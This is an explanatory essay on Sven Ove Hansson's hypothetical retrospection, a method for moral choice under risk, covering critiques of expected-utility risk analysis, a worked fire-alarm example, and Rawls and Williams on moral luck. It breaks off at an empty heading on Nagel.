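# Hypothetical Retrospection: Choosing Under Risk by Asking What Could Be Defended Afterwards

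## Why ordinary risk calculations were thought insufficient

Hypothetical retrospection is a method for making moral decisions when outcomes are uncertain. The decision-maker lists her options and imagines several ways the future could develop after each one (the branches). She then imagines looking back from a later point in each branch and asks whether she could morally defend her choice. She judges it by the information she had when she chose and the values she holds while deliberating. She may choose an option if she could defend it in every branch, including those that end badly.

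The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, of the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, published the method in a 2007 paper and returned to it in his book *The Ethics of Risk* (2013). Kolker, Dennis and colleagues later programmed it for single choices in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023), and Kolker, Pereira and colleagues extended the program to sequences of actions in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025). Hansson wanted such a method because he thinks risk analysts' usual calculations leave things out.

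### Risk and uncertainty

Decision theory, the study of how to choose well given one's beliefs and aims, distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A person decides under *risk* when she knows the probabilities of the possible outcomes but not which one will happen, as in a bet at roulette. She decides under *uncertainty* when she does not know the probabilities, or knows them only roughly. Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi (2022) illustrate uncertainty with examples from the economist John Maynard Keynes, such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead. Keynes thought that nobody had a scientific basis for assigning any probability to such things.

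Decisions under pure risk, where the probabilities are known, are rare. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, found clear cases only in textbook examples, such as dice and coins that everyone assumes are fair. An analyst who treats a real decision as a decision under risk is therefore simplifying it. This is sometimes harmless, and Hansson's entry *Risk* (2007) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a technical component with a long, well-documented history, whose failure rate engineers can treat as known. For a new type of component, they have only expert estimates, which may be wrong. Hansson points out that for a layperson, the possibility of expert error may be the larger part of the danger, and that it is not irrational for her to take it into account.

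Risk analysts also use "risk" to mean the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this usage to the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear power plants.

### Expected utility and maximin

That number is a special case of *expected utility*. Utility is a numerical measure of how good or bad an outcome is. To find the expected utility of an option, one multiplies the utility (u) of each possible outcome by its probability (p) and adds up the results:

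p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The rule is then to choose the option with the highest total. Briggs (2015), in a review of the philosopher Lara Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, called this the "reigning orthodoxy" among decision theorists.

Hansson's 2007 paper gives a simple example that measures harm in deaths. Under the rule, a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths counts the same as one certain death, because 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. Hansson acknowledges that expected utility theory doesn't require valuing deaths by simple addition. An analyst could treat a thousand deaths at once as more than a thousand times worse than one. But almost all risk analysis does use simple addition, and this practice is his main target.

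The best-known rival rule is *maximin*, which *Principles of Choice in Games Against Nature* defines as choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In Hansson's example, maximin favours the one certain death, since the other option could kill a thousand people. It would do so even if the chance of the larger disaster were one in a billion. It would also favour 500 certain deaths over that one-in-a-billion chance, which few people would accept as a policy. Maximin needs no probabilities, so it works under complete uncertainty, but it ignores any probabilities that are available.

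A famous dispute in political philosophy depended on whether people know their chances when they choose. John Rawls asked what kind of society people would choose if they did not know which position in it they would occupy. He argued for maximin, which means making the worst position as good as possible. John Harsanyi had already considered nearly the same question and arrived at expected utility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Rawls's choosers have no idea how likely they are to end up in a given position, while Harsanyi's know that if a fifth of the population will be migrant workers, each of them has a 20 per cent chance of becoming one.

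### What the sum leaves out

The usual argument for maximising expected utility is that it works in the long run, and Hansson accepts this for some decisions. Suppose a region can expect 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. Chance evens out over so many separate accidents, so about 100 more people will actually die each year if seat belts are optional.

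Minimizing expected deaths tends to save lives over many decisions, but chance does not even out in a single unusual one. For example, a 0.001 probability of an event that kills 50 people has a lower expected toll than a 0.1 probability of an event that kills one (0.05 deaths against 0.1), but someone who chooses the first cannot know that fewer people will die. An authority can recover some of the long-run benefit by committing itself to the rule for a whole class of decisions, as Hansson suggests for safety equipment in cars. This does not work for nuclear war, because no class of decisions is large enough to even out its effects.

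Hansson's more serious complaint concerns who bears the risk. A chemical factory has a gas leak, and only one repairman on hand can fix it. If the managers send him in, he has a 0.9 probability of dying in an explosion just after he finishes. If they release the gas instead, each of 10,000 people nearby has a 0.001 probability of dying. The expected toll is 0.9 deaths if they send him and 10 if they release the gas, so the rule requires them to send him. Hansson argues that a rational decision-maker may refuse, because sending the repairman would be unfair to one person and infringe his rights. He does not argue that sending the repairman would be wrong.

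This is a hard case for Hansson because sparing the repairman leads to about nine more deaths on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a version that isolates the point better, where the choice is between exposing one person to a 0.9 probability of death and exposing each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01. The expected numbers of deaths are 0.9 and 1, so the rule still requires the first option. Many people would accept the extra 0.1 expected deaths to avoid putting one person at such high risk.

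Adding everyone's gains and losses together also leaves out who receives the gains and who bears the losses. Hansson describes a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefit to the whole population outweighs the harm to health. The neighbours bear all of the harm but receive only a small share of the benefit.

Expected utility calculations also ignore whether people agreed to a risk. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* notes that they make no moral distinction between exposing oneself to a serious danger for some advantage and exposing someone else to it for the same advantage. Hansson thinks that much public argument about technology is really about imposing risks on others. Supporters of nuclear energy, for example, stress how small the risks are, while opponents object to the act of risking a calamity, however improbable.

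In 2004, Hansson proposed starting instead from each person's moral right not to have others expose her to danger. Other considerations can override this right. His preliminary answer to when they do was that others may expose a person to a risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers, for instance, endanger each other, but each gains from being allowed to drive. Under this proposal, a planner who shows that a risk is worth taking in total must also justify exposing each particular person to it.

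Another complaint is that expected utility rules out special caution about very large disasters, at least when the analyst counts deaths by plain addition. This is the most contestable complaint. *Risk Ethics* notes that some people regard this feature as useful protection against expensive over-caution. Those who want the caution can also keep formal decision theory, because Buchak's theory, which Briggs reviewed, lets a rational agent be averse to risk in a way that the orthodox theory does not. But her theory changes how one agent weighs her own prospects, so it doesn't address the cases of the repairman or the factory's neighbours.

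### The instability argument

In a 2007 paper, Hansson adds a different kind of objection, which leads directly to the method. He says that maximising expected utility is "not a stable strategy". People adopt the rule before an accident and abandon it when they have to answer for it. An official can defend a small probability of disaster beforehand as an acceptable part of a calculation that comes out well overall. But once the accident has happened, hardly anyone says that the deaths were regrettable but part of a sound calculation, although a consistent believer in the calculation ought to say so. The standard engineering example is the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car with a fuel tank prone to catch fire when another vehicle hit the car from behind.

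A defender of expected utility can reply that when people don't accept a calculation after an accident, this does not show that it was wrong. Someone who declined a bad bet may regret it when the long shot comes in, but he was still right to decline. After a disaster, people are grieving and angry, and they tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. On this view, their reaction is evidence about people rather than about the calculation, which is meant partly to protect decisions from such reactions.

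The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended cost-benefit analysis, the version of this approach that puts all effects into money, on similar grounds. *The Interdependence of Risk and Moral Theory* (Erman and Möller, 2018) summarises his argument that the analysis corrects the many biases that distort people's understanding of risk, along with a reply by the philosopher Andreas Christiansen. Christiansen accepts that the analysis can correct false beliefs about how severe a harm is and reveal neglected costs. But he denies that people make a cognitive error when they value a statistical life differently in different settings, since they may have good reasons to do so.

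Christiansen's distinction is useful here, although he was not writing about Hansson's argument. The defender's reply succeeds if the public condemns a decision after an accident because it now misjudges how likely the accident was, but it does not answer the complaint that the victims never agreed to the danger and gained nothing from it, which was equally true before the accident. The instability argument is therefore weak without the complaints about fairness and consent, which explain why the later judgement should count for more than the earlier one.

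There is also a practical problem with relying on expected utility. Its long-run defence assumes that an authority will keep to the rule across many decisions, but an authority that drops the rule after every disaster will never get the long-run benefit. This is a reason to ask in advance whether one could still stand by a decision if it went badly, though it does not show that the rule is false.

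### Ethics and decision theory

The complaints about risk analysis rest on a disagreement about how ethics and decision theory fit together. On the conventional view, ethics covers how good or bad outcomes are when one knows what will happen, and decision theory combines those values with probabilities to determine what it is rational to do. Given the values of X and Y, for example, decision theory can derive the value of a 50 per cent chance of each with no further moral input.

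Hansson calls it "grossly misleading" to judge a gamble morally using only the probabilities and the value each outcome would have if it were certain. It also matters who is gambling, with whose life, and with what intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares throwing a brick from a high building at somebody with throwing one without checking whether anybody is below. The moral difference between the two is not obviously a difference in probability. According to the entry, even describing outcomes so fully that they include violated rights and bad intentions would miss whatever is wrong with taking the risk itself, which is not a feature of any one outcome.

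Erman and Möller also reject the division of labour, but they doubt that the criticism has equal force against every theory. A utilitarian who holds that an act is right if it turns out best can treat uncertainty as one more practical difficulty. Hansson had considered that position and thought it unhelpful. If an engineer sends a heavy transport over a bridge that has a 50 per cent chance of collapse, and the bridge holds, then on this view she acted rightly, but she could not have used the theory to know that beforehand.

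The other familiar moral theories have trouble with risk too. If a person's right not to be killed forbids every act that makes her death slightly more likely, nobody may drive a car in her town. The philosopher Robert Nozick saw that a tradition that counts even the theft of a pin as a violation provides no basis for setting a probability below which the right lapses. Theories that base morality on agreement also struggle, because if everyone must actually consent to every risk, anyone can veto it, and Hansson predicts "a society of stalemates".

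Hansson offers hypothetical retrospection as a framework for moral argument, not as a complete moral theory that would replace these. He intends it to sharpen people's intuitions about risky choices and improve the reasons they give for them. The person who looks back from an imagined future still has to bring her own view of what makes a choice defensible, so two people with different moral views can both follow the method faithfully and still disagree. Because the method works with different moral theories, Kolker and colleagues could run it in their 2023 program with one that judges acts by their consequences, with one that forbids certain acts outright, and with both together.

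## The procedure, step by step

Hansson (2007), in *Hypothetical Retrospection*, sums up his method in three principles, which come to this:

1. To carry out a hypothetical retrospection is to judge a decision, against the other options that were open, from an imagined later time in one of the branches. The decision-maker uses her present values and asks what she was justified in believing when she chose.
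2. She should search systematically for viewpoints, looking above all for the future in which each option would be hardest to defend morally.
3. If some option is morally acceptable from every viewpoint that could follow it, she should choose such an option. If no option passes, she should choose one whose worst moral violation in any branch is smallest.

A viewpoint is a point in time within a branch, such as the morning after a fire.

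### Drawing up the options

The decision-maker first needs a list of options, and drawing up a good one is often most of the work. Hansson (1994), in *Decision Theory*, cites a study by the management scholar Henry Mintzberg and two coauthors, who found that finding and designing possible solutions dominated the other phases in 21 of 25 decision processes. But decision theorists have written almost entirely about the final choice. People often know what a decision is for but not whether they have found every option, which Hansson calls having an unfinished list of alternatives.

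An incomplete list of options is a particular problem for hypothetical retrospection because every judgement in it is a comparison. As Kolker and colleagues (2023) put it, choosing A when B is available means choosing A-instead-of-B. They use Hansson's example of someone who can either take an apple or toss a coin that wins her a holiday in Hawaii if it lands heads. If she tosses and loses, she gets nothing, but she can defend the choice because she had an even chance of something far better than an apple. If she takes the apple, nothing goes wrong, but she has to admit that she passed up that chance for very little. If nobody had mentioned the coin, taking the apple would have been fine. So a decision-maker who overlooks a good option can make a poor choice look defensible.

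Hansson later wrote about decision structuring, his term for how people set up a decision before they make it. Erman and Möller summarise the ten parts of decision structuring he identified, which include setting the scope, meaning the issues the decision will settle, and listing the options. He concludes that nobody can structure a decision in an ethically neutral way.

The way a decision is framed determines which options are compared. With nuclear waste, one can ask where to put the waste that power plants have produced and will go on producing, or whether to produce any more of it. Because the first question leaves out the option of closing the plants, supporters of nuclear power tend to prefer it and opponents tend to prefer the second. Similarly, a mining company may answer complaints about rock falls by saying that the miners knew the dangers when they took the job. Hansson replies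 that the miners chose danger and wages as a package, and that other people had decided which packages to offer. A mine owner who looks back on a fatal rock fall therefore can't defend himself by listing only the miners' options, because he also had the option of making the mine safer.

There is no rule for when to stop looking for options. Mintzberg and his coauthors found that decision-makers who cannot find an acceptable solution typically go back and develop more, which seems sensible when every option on the list fails.

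### Finding the hardest viewpoint

Each option could lead to more branches than anyone can examine, so Hansson tells the decision-maker to look for those that could affect her decision. His rule of thumb is to find out when each option would be hardest to defend. In this approach, which he calls "refutationist", she treats each option much as a scientist treats a hypothesis, by trying to show that it is wrong.

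He also offers a simplified version for risk managers: "make a decision that you can defend also if an accident happens." He thinks this would often guide them better than a cost-benefit analysis. It differs from the full method because a decision is not always hardest to defend after an accident. Suppose a hospital's managers spend their whole equipment budget on flood barriers. They can easily defend this after a flood, but will find it harder in a dry year when patients have died for lack of a scanner.

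Kolker and colleagues describe the search as one for the *most probable* developments that are hard to defend, while Hansson's 2007 principles mention only the difficulty of defending them. The difference is smaller than it looks, since a decision-maker who reaches a very improbable branch can cite its improbability in her defence. But without some limit on how far-fetched a branch may be, she could keep inventing worse ones forever.

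Hansson had suggested one limit on which unknown dangers to consider in *Decision Theory*. Raising the pensions of government officials might, through some unknown chain of events, lead to a nuclear war, but so might not raising them. There is no reason to take one possibility more seriously than the other, so the decision-maker can leave both out. Releasing a new species of earthworm, however, might do harm that nobody has thought of, and leaving the old earthworms alone carries much less of this uncertainty. Hansson considers such an asymmetry necessary for unknown dangers to count, but not sufficient. He would also ask whether the thing is new, whether its effects are limited in space and time, and whether it disturbs a complex system such as an ecosystem.

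Some branches depend on what the decision-maker does later. According to Kolker and colleagues, Hansson sees no reason to exclude these, because people do not fully control their future actions. Someone who buys a small boat and intends to wear a life jacket on every trip should therefore include a branch in which she stops wearing it.

### How far ahead to look, and at what

Hansson expects that the hardest viewpoint will seldom lie in the far future, so the time horizon can usually be fairly short. The further ahead the decision-maker looks, the less she can tell what difference her choice will make, so the distant branches that follow one option differ less in value from those that follow another.

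Hansson claims this only for typical cases. It holds when uncertainty affects all the options alike, as with the pensions, but an option may carry a specific danger that lasts. Radioactive waste is an example, since physicists can predict its decay over thousands of years far better than anyone can predict politics over fifty. In such a case, the hardest viewpoint may lie long after the decision-maker's death. He then asks her to imagine a judge who shares her moral standards.

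The branches must also be comparable. In Hansson's example, a woman chooses between receiving 10,000 euros in a month and receiving a lottery ticket with a 50 per cent chance of winning 30,000 euros in a year. If she looks back after one month, she compares money in the bank with a ticket whose result she does not know. She should look back after a year instead, when the result is known. Hansson compares looking back after one month to judging two opera performances from a sound recording of one and a silent film of the other.

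In his work on structuring, Hansson uses "horizon" more broadly, to cover everything about an outcome that people take into account. He imagines a company whose analysts expect two workers to die in accidents during a large road project. Opponents want to stop the project for this reason. The company replies that the money would then go to other road projects, where three deaths would be expected among the same number of workers, so stopping this one would lead to one more death. Both sides may have their numbers right. They disagree about whether to count what the workers would otherwise have been doing, which most discussions of workplace safety leave out. Someone using hypothetical retrospection has to settle this before comparing branches, and then describe every branch in the same way.

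When she looks back, she judges the whole course of events from the decision onwards, not only the end state. If a company hides a danger from its customers and nobody comes to harm, the end state may look the same as if it had been honest, but the deception still counts against the decision. Kolker and colleagues stress that Hansson uses "consequences" broadly enough to include who did something and with what intention. Viewpoints can lie anywhere along a branch. In their 2025 paper, Kolker and colleagues note that their method simplifies Hansson's by using only viewpoints at the ends of branches.

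### Appealing to the other branches

An option must be defensible from every viewpoint, even though almost any choice has some future in which it turns out badly. Hansson makes this demand workable by allowing the decision-maker to mention, in any branch, the futures that did not happen. In his words, "in each branch we can refer to all the others." The decision-maker did not know at the time which branch would come about, so she had to prepare for several.

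He gives the example of a factory owner who installs an expensive fire alarm in a building he will use only temporarily. By the time the building closes, the alarm has never gone off. The owner can still say he was right to install it, because when he made the decision, a fire might have broken out and the alarm might have saved lives. He can make the same argument before he buys the alarm, by imagining the day the building closes.

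The same reasoning can count against a choice that turned out well. Kolker and colleagues describe a company that can make a beauty product or research a drug with a 50 per cent chance of saving lives. If it chooses the research and finds nothing, it has a good defence. If it makes the beauty product and everything goes to plan, it has still given up that chance of saving lives.

Because all the viewpoints share the same past, the decision-maker's defences must be consistent with each other. She cannot say in one branch that a fire was too unlikely to worry about and in another that it was likely enough to justify any expense.

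An option does not have to be the best to pass. Several can pass, and the decision-maker may then choose any of them, even if she thinks some are morally better than others.

### Probabilities as arguments

In hypothetical retrospection, probabilities are among the reasons a decision-maker can give for or against a choice, rather than fixed weights as in an expected utility calculation. If a precaution would help in only one branch, she can argue for or against it based on how likely that branch is. Hansson allows her to do this without numbers, because people can sometimes tell which of two events is more plausible without being able to put a probability on either.

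Some of these arguments are very strong. In Hansson's seat belt example, a minister who leaves belts optional will have to look back on about 100 additional deaths every year, and she can't call them bad luck. If her aim was to reduce road deaths, she can say almost nothing in her defense. But she may also have wanted to avoid paternalism, which Hansson notes is the most common objection to seat belt laws, and citing the deaths does not answer that objection. To include it in an expected utility calculation, an analyst would have to decide how many deaths the freedom not to wear a belt is worth.

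According to Hansson, expected utility maximisation requires its users to assign an exact probability to every possible event and to use these probabilities as weights in every decision. His framework requires neither, though he does not object to doing either where it makes sense.

Arguments are weaker when they rest on poor probability estimates. Hansson describes a doctor who can prescribe either of two drugs, which are otherwise alike. An expert committee puts the chance of a cure at 70 per cent for drug A and 80 per cent for drug B. Hansson leaves the reader to work through the case. Prescribing drug A is hardest to defend from the viewpoint in which the patient has taken it and is still ill. If the committee's figures were solid, the doctor has to admit that she knowingly gave up a better chance of a cure, but if they were little more than guesses, she can say that she had no firm reason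 to think B was better. Hansson claims more generally that uncertainty tends to widen the range of permissible choices, and he calls this "uncertainty transduction".

A defender of expected utility would object that the doctor should choose drug B, since even a shaky estimate slightly favours it and there is no reason to prefer A. Hansson could agree that B is the better choice but deny that the doctor is required to make it. A more awkward consequence is that his principle seems to give a doctor who never looks up the figures more freedom than one who does. The natural reply is that a doctor must answer for what she was justified in believing, and she was not justified in remaining unsure if she could easily have checked.

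### A worked example

Hansson gives no figures for his factory owner, so the ones below are invented. The owner can do nothing, install an alarm for 20,000 euros or install sprinklers for 400,000 euros. A fire would kill five workers if he does nothing, one with an alarm and none with sprinklers. The chance of a fire while he uses the building is 1 per cent. Each death counts as a loss of 10 million euros, and the table leaves out damage to property.

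| Option | Loss if there is no fire (euros) | Deaths in a fire | Loss if there is a fire (euros) | Expected loss, 1% chance of fire (euros) | Expected loss, 0.04% chance of fire (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5 | 50,000,000 | 500,000 | 20,000 |
| Alarm | 20,000 | 1 | 10,020,000 | 120,000 | 24,000 |
| Sprinklers | 400,000 | 0 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |

With a 1 per cent chance of fire, the expected loss with the alarm is its price plus 1 per cent of 10 million euros, or 20,000 + 100,000 = 120,000 euros. This is the lowest of the three, so someone maximising expected utility installs the alarm. Someone following maximin installs the sprinklers, which limit his loss to 400,000 euros at most.

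Hypothetical retrospection requires the owner to look back from six viewpoints, since each of the three options may or may not be followed by a fire. He also needs to know what else he would do with the money, which is not in the table. In Hansson's version, paying for the sprinklers would have made other investments impossible. Suppose those investments are safety guards for the machines in the owner's main factory, which save one life, on average, for every 10 million euros spent.

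If he does nothing and there is a fire, five people die. A 20,000-euro alarm would probably have saved four of them. With a 1 per cent chance of fire, it would have saved 0.04 lives on average, at 500,000 euros per life. The guards would have cost twenty times as much per life, so he cannot defend having done nothing. If he does nothing and there is *no* fire, he is better off than under any other option. He still cannot defend the decision by saying that he was lucky, because he exposed five people to a danger that he could have cut by four-fifths for very little money.

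If he installs the alarm and there is no fire, he has spent 20,000 euros on a device that never rang. In Hansson's account, he can defend the choice by saying that there might have been a fire, and then the alarm would have saved lives.

The alarm is hardest to defend from the viewpoint after a fire in which one worker has died who would have lived with sprinklers. The owner may bitterly regret not having installed them. But they would have cost another 380,000 euros, and with a 1 per cent chance of fire they would have saved another 0.01 lives on average. The same money spent on machine guards saves 0.038 lives on average, nearly four times as many. He can tell the worker's family that he took the danger of fire seriously and used the rest of the money where he had reason to think it would protect more people. This is a good defence only if he did use it that way. If he kept the 380,000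 euros as profit, he has to argue that a 1 per cent chance of one more death was not worth that much to prevent, and the family may reasonably reject that argument.

His two defences of the alarm are consistent. In one branch he says that a fire was likely enough to justify spending 20,000 euros, and in the other that it was not likely enough to justify spending 400,000.

If he installs the sprinklers and there is a fire, everyone survives and he has nothing to explain. The sprinklers are harder to defend from the viewpoint in which there is no fire, which is 99 times as likely. The building closes, the sprinklers have never run, and someone in the main factory may have been killed by a machine that had no guard. He can point to the fire that might have happened, but he gave up a larger expected benefit to protect against it. If he gave up only profit, however, nobody has a moral complaint.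 The sprinklers would then pass too, and he could choose them even though their expected loss is more than three times that of the alarm.

With these figures, the method supports the same option as expected utility. But the owner's case for the alarm depends on what he did with the money he saved, and the calculation cannot show this.

### When a fire is much less likely

Now suppose that the chance of fire is only 0.04 per cent, or 1 in 2,500. The expected loss from doing nothing falls to 20,000 euros (0.0004 × 50 million). The expected loss with the alarm is 24,000 euros: the 20,000 the owner pays for it, plus 4,000 for the remaining 0.04 per cent chance of one death. Doing nothing now has the higher expected utility. The question is whether the owner could defend doing nothing after a fire that killed five people.

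The owner could argue that the alarm was useful in only one branch and that this branch was very unlikely, which Hansson accepts as a valid kind of argument. Someone with 2,500 such buildings could expect one fire. Alarms in all of them would cost 50 million euros and save four lives, or 12.5 million euros per life. If the owner of the single building spent his 20,000 euros on machine guards instead, he saved 0.002 lives on average, while the alarm would have saved 0.0016. That is a decent defence even on the morning after the fire, though it would take courage to make it to the families.

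It depends heavily on his estimate of the chance of fire, however. The two options break even at 0.05 per cent, and he assumed 0.04 per cent. If that figure came from insurers' records of thousands of similar buildings, he can rely on it. If it was his own guess, he has chosen to leave five people without an alarm because of a difference he could not have detected.

The defence is even worse if he kept the money, because the workers then bore all of the risk and he received all of the benefit. Hansson discusses the legal scholar Stephen Gilles's test of whether an average person would take the precaution if she bore both the costs and the benefits. Divided among five workers, the alarm costs 4,000 euros each. It lowers each worker's chance of dying in a fire from 4 in 10,000 to just under 1 in 10,000, if all five are equally likely to be the one whom the alarm fails to save. Many people would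 probably keep the 4,000 euros, so the owner may well pass the test. But Hansson thinks the test is too lax. Some people are more cautious than average, and no one is entitled to impose a risk on them just because most people would accept it. The owner never asked these five workers whether they would accept the risk.

The alarm is easier to defend. If there is no fire, the owner has spent 20,000 euros on a small improvement in safety, which wrongs nobody. If there is a fire, he has saved four lives and can give strong reasons for not having bought sprinklers. An owner who would otherwise keep the money should therefore install the alarm, even though doing nothing has the higher expected utility. An owner who would otherwise spend it on machine guards can probably defend either choice.

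A defender of expected utility will ask when this reasoning stops justifying the alarm. If the chance of fire were 0.001 per cent, the alarm would cost 500 million euros for each life it saved on average, and the owner could still say that buying it wronged nobody. Someone who reasoned this way about every small danger would soon have no money left for the large ones. Hansson has to answer that buying the alarm then becomes hardest to defend in the branch without a fire, where the owner must explain what else he could have done with the money. But Hansson doesn't say how low the probability must be for this to happen, so the owner has to judge it for himself.

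## Setting the standard: blameless when chosen, or justified by the result

When the factory owner looks back on a fire that killed one of his workers, he may think that having had good reasons when he bought the alarm is enough to defend his decision. The worker's family may think that a safety decision is only as good as its result. Hansson takes the owner's view, and John Rawls had already taken much the same view of how a person should plan her life. The British philosopher Bernard Williams disagreed with Rawls, arguing in his 1976 paper "Moral Luck" that only the result can justify some choices.

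### Rawls on never having to blame oneself

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, starts from an idea of the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick. According to Sidgwick, a person's good on the whole is what she would want now if she could accurately foresee and fully imagine the consequences of everything she might do. Rawls applies this to a *plan of life*, the way a person arranges her aims over time. The rational plan is the one she would choose with *deliberative rationality*, that is, after careful reflection, with no errors of reasoning and no confusion about what she really wants.

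Rawls calls a person's plan *objectively rational* if she would choose it with full information. Nobody has full information, so the most she can do is reason well from what she knows, and Rawls calls a plan reached this way *subjectively rational*. If such a plan turns out badly because her beliefs were understandably mistaken, Rawls does not fault her, but he would if she had jumped to conclusions.

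She does not have to find the best plan, either. Thinking takes time and effort, so Rawls tells her to settle for a good enough plan once more thinking would probably not be worth the effort. But she is irrational if she refuses to think and then runs into trouble that she later admits she should have thought ahead to avoid.

Rawls draws from this the guiding principle that a rational person acts so that he "need never blame himself no matter how his plans finally work out". Any risk he takes must be worth taking, so that if the worst thing he had reason to foresee happens, he can still say that his choice was above criticism. The principle doesn't protect him from misfortune, or even from regret. A woman who trained as a typesetter just before computers took over the trade may well wish she had trained for something else, but if she had no way of knowing, she has no reason to reproach herself.

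Freedom from regret does not prove that a plan was rational. As Rawls points out, the person may have overlooked a much better plan, and she can't regret rejecting a plan she never considered. The same problem affects hypothetical retrospection when the list of options is incomplete.

Rawls also explains why a person should care what her later self will think. She is one person living through time, so she should not give her later self grounds for complaint. Rawls calls this responsibility to self and notes that it resembles the principles that govern what people owe each other. He also uses it in his theory of justice, where people who choose the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it cannot agree to rules they might reproach themselves for choosing if they end up badly off.

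### From one's own life to other people's

Hansson lists Rawls's principle among the forerunners of his method. He keeps the idea that a choice should be defensible in hindsight however things turn out, and he also judges it by what the person was justified in believing at the time. Both men accept a choice that the reasons permitted but did not require. But Hansson applies the test to single decisions, so the factory owner can use it without having a view about his life as a whole.

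The larger change is in who may complain. In Rawls's account of life plans, it is the later self, who gets both the benefits and the costs. Hansson thinks much of his method would also work for private decisions, but he is mainly interested in decisions that affect others. A woman who puts her savings into a risky company at good odds and loses them can tell herself the bet was sensible. If she had invested her neighbour's savings without asking, the same odds would hardly satisfy the neighbour. To be blameless in Hansson's sense, she needs moral reasons as well as prudent ones.

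Williams saw a related difficulty in Rawls. Rawls did not mean his principle to settle how bold or cautious a person should be. Williams replied that if I must answer to my later self as I would to another person, then I am a trustee of my own future, and trustees have to be careful. A trustee may not gamble with children's money even if all the winnings would go to the children, and winning does not remove the objection. (Williams also objected that the later self's preferences are partly a product of the earlier choice.)

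The argument about trustees is not very strong against Rawls, because an adult can accept a risk on her own behalf and small children can't. But the people Hansson writes about, such as employers and public officials, are often in a trustee's position. When they adopt Rawls's standard, they take on a stricter duty of care than a person planning her own life.

### Gauguin's gamble

In Williams's main example, loosely based on the painter Paul Gauguin, Gauguin leaves his family for a life in which he can paint. Williams stipulates that this Gauguin cares about his family's claims on him and knows what his neglect will mean for them. A man who felt nothing for his family would not interest Williams here, because he would run no moral risk.

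The argument starts from the fact that when Gauguin leaves, he does not know whether he has the ability to become a great painter, and he can find out only by trying.

Williams then argues that no moral rule could have permitted the choice in advance. A rule that great artists may neglect their families is useless to a man who doesn't yet know whether he is one. Extending it to anyone convinced that he is a great artist would reward obstinacy and self-delusion. Requiring the conviction to be reasonable does not help, because it is unclear what would make it reasonable, and Williams asks whether Gauguin is supposed to consult professors of art.

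If nothing available at the time could justify the choice, Williams says that only its later success could. If Gauguin fails, he has no basis for thinking he was justified. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* explains, success depends partly on luck, so whether a choice was rationally justified sometimes depends on luck too.

But only some failures count against him. If Gauguin is injured on the way to Tahiti and can never paint again, his family has suffered for nothing, but he will never know whether he was wrong to go. Williams calls this failure *extrinsic* to the project. It leaves Gauguin without a justification, but it does not show that he was unjustified. If he reaches Tahiti and paints badly, the failure is *intrinsic* and shows that he was unjustified. The cause of an intrinsic failure can lie partly outside the person who made the choice. Tolstoy's Anna Karenina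 leaves her husband and son for Vronsky, and Williams says that her project would have failed intrinsically if Vronsky had killed himself, but only extrinsically if he had died in an accident.

To explain why the outcome should justify Gauguin's choice instead of merely pleasing or disappointing him, Williams compares it with ordinary decisions. A man who buys a used car after careful checks will be annoyed if it breaks down, but he can stand by how he chose it, because he will buy other cars and knows no better method. Gauguin will not face his choice again. If he succeeds, painting will give his life much of its meaning, so he will be unable to wish, all things considered, that he had stayed. If he fails, he will have only his regrets. His deepest feelings about the decision therefore depend on how it turns out, and in that sense success can justify it *for him*.

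Hansson, too, thinks that a way of choosing that works over many cases may be hard to defend in a unique one, which is part of his argument against expected utility. But he concludes that someone facing a unique decision must look for other reasons before she acts, whereas Williams thinks that for a few such decisions she can only wait for the result.

Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, tries six interpretations of Gauguin's justification and finds problems with all of them. The justification can't simply be the value of the paintings, because then it would not matter whether he failed through injury or lack of talent, and because Anna's success would have produced nothing comparable for the world. It can't simply be self-fulfilment either, since a man might find fulfilment in painting badly. Lang thinks the best reading is that success changes the perspective from which Gauguin judges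 his choice. But Lang then imagines a Gauguin who paints nothing much, is disappointed, and gradually comes to feel that the attempt was worthwhile in itself. This change of perspective removes his regrets, but it hardly seems to justify abandoning his family.

The step about moral rules also looks weak. All the rules that Williams considers depend on Gauguin's talent. Other rules might concern what a father owes his children regardless of his talent, such as providing for them before he leaves. And if no acceptable rule permitted Gauguin to leave, most people would conclude that he should have stayed. Williams needs a further reason to think that success could make up for the lack of such a rule, and he relies on the claim about Gauguin's later feelings.

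### The lorry driver

Williams also describes a feeling he calls *agent-regret*. In his example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. A passenger in the cab will regret the death, but the driver regrets it as something *he* did. Other people will rightly try to comfort him by telling him he was not to blame, but they would have some doubts about a driver who accepted this too readily.

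Williams offers a test for the regret of someone who has caused damage by accident. Suppose an insurance company has already paid the victim. If the payment settles the matter in the person's mind, his regret is of a kind that an outsider could share. The lorry driver, however, is likely to feel that he should do something himself, even if there is nothing he can do.

R. Jay Wallace, a philosopher at Berkeley whose book *The View from Here* (2013) is about such backward-looking attitudes, doubts that agency is what matters most. In *Replies*, he suggests that people feel this kind of distress mainly when an event damages something they are attached to. The child's parents did nothing to cause the accident, yet their grief is much worse than the driver's. Jules Holroyd objected with the example of a traffic engineer who had lobbied for lower speed limits in the area. The accident bears on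 her project, but nobody expects her to react as the driver does. Wallace answers that her project can continue and may even benefit from the publicity, while the parents have lost their child. This explains why the engineer and the parents react differently, but not why the driver is distressed, since the driver may never have seen the child before. Williams therefore seems to be right that having done the thing matters in itself.

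But agent-regret does not show that the driver chose wrongly, so someone who accepts Rawls's principle can agree with everything Williams says about him. The driver wishes he had not been on that road and may want to make amends, but he has no reason to condemn his decision to drive. To reject Rawls's standard, one needs a case in which the result changes the judgement of the choice.

### Nagel and luck in results

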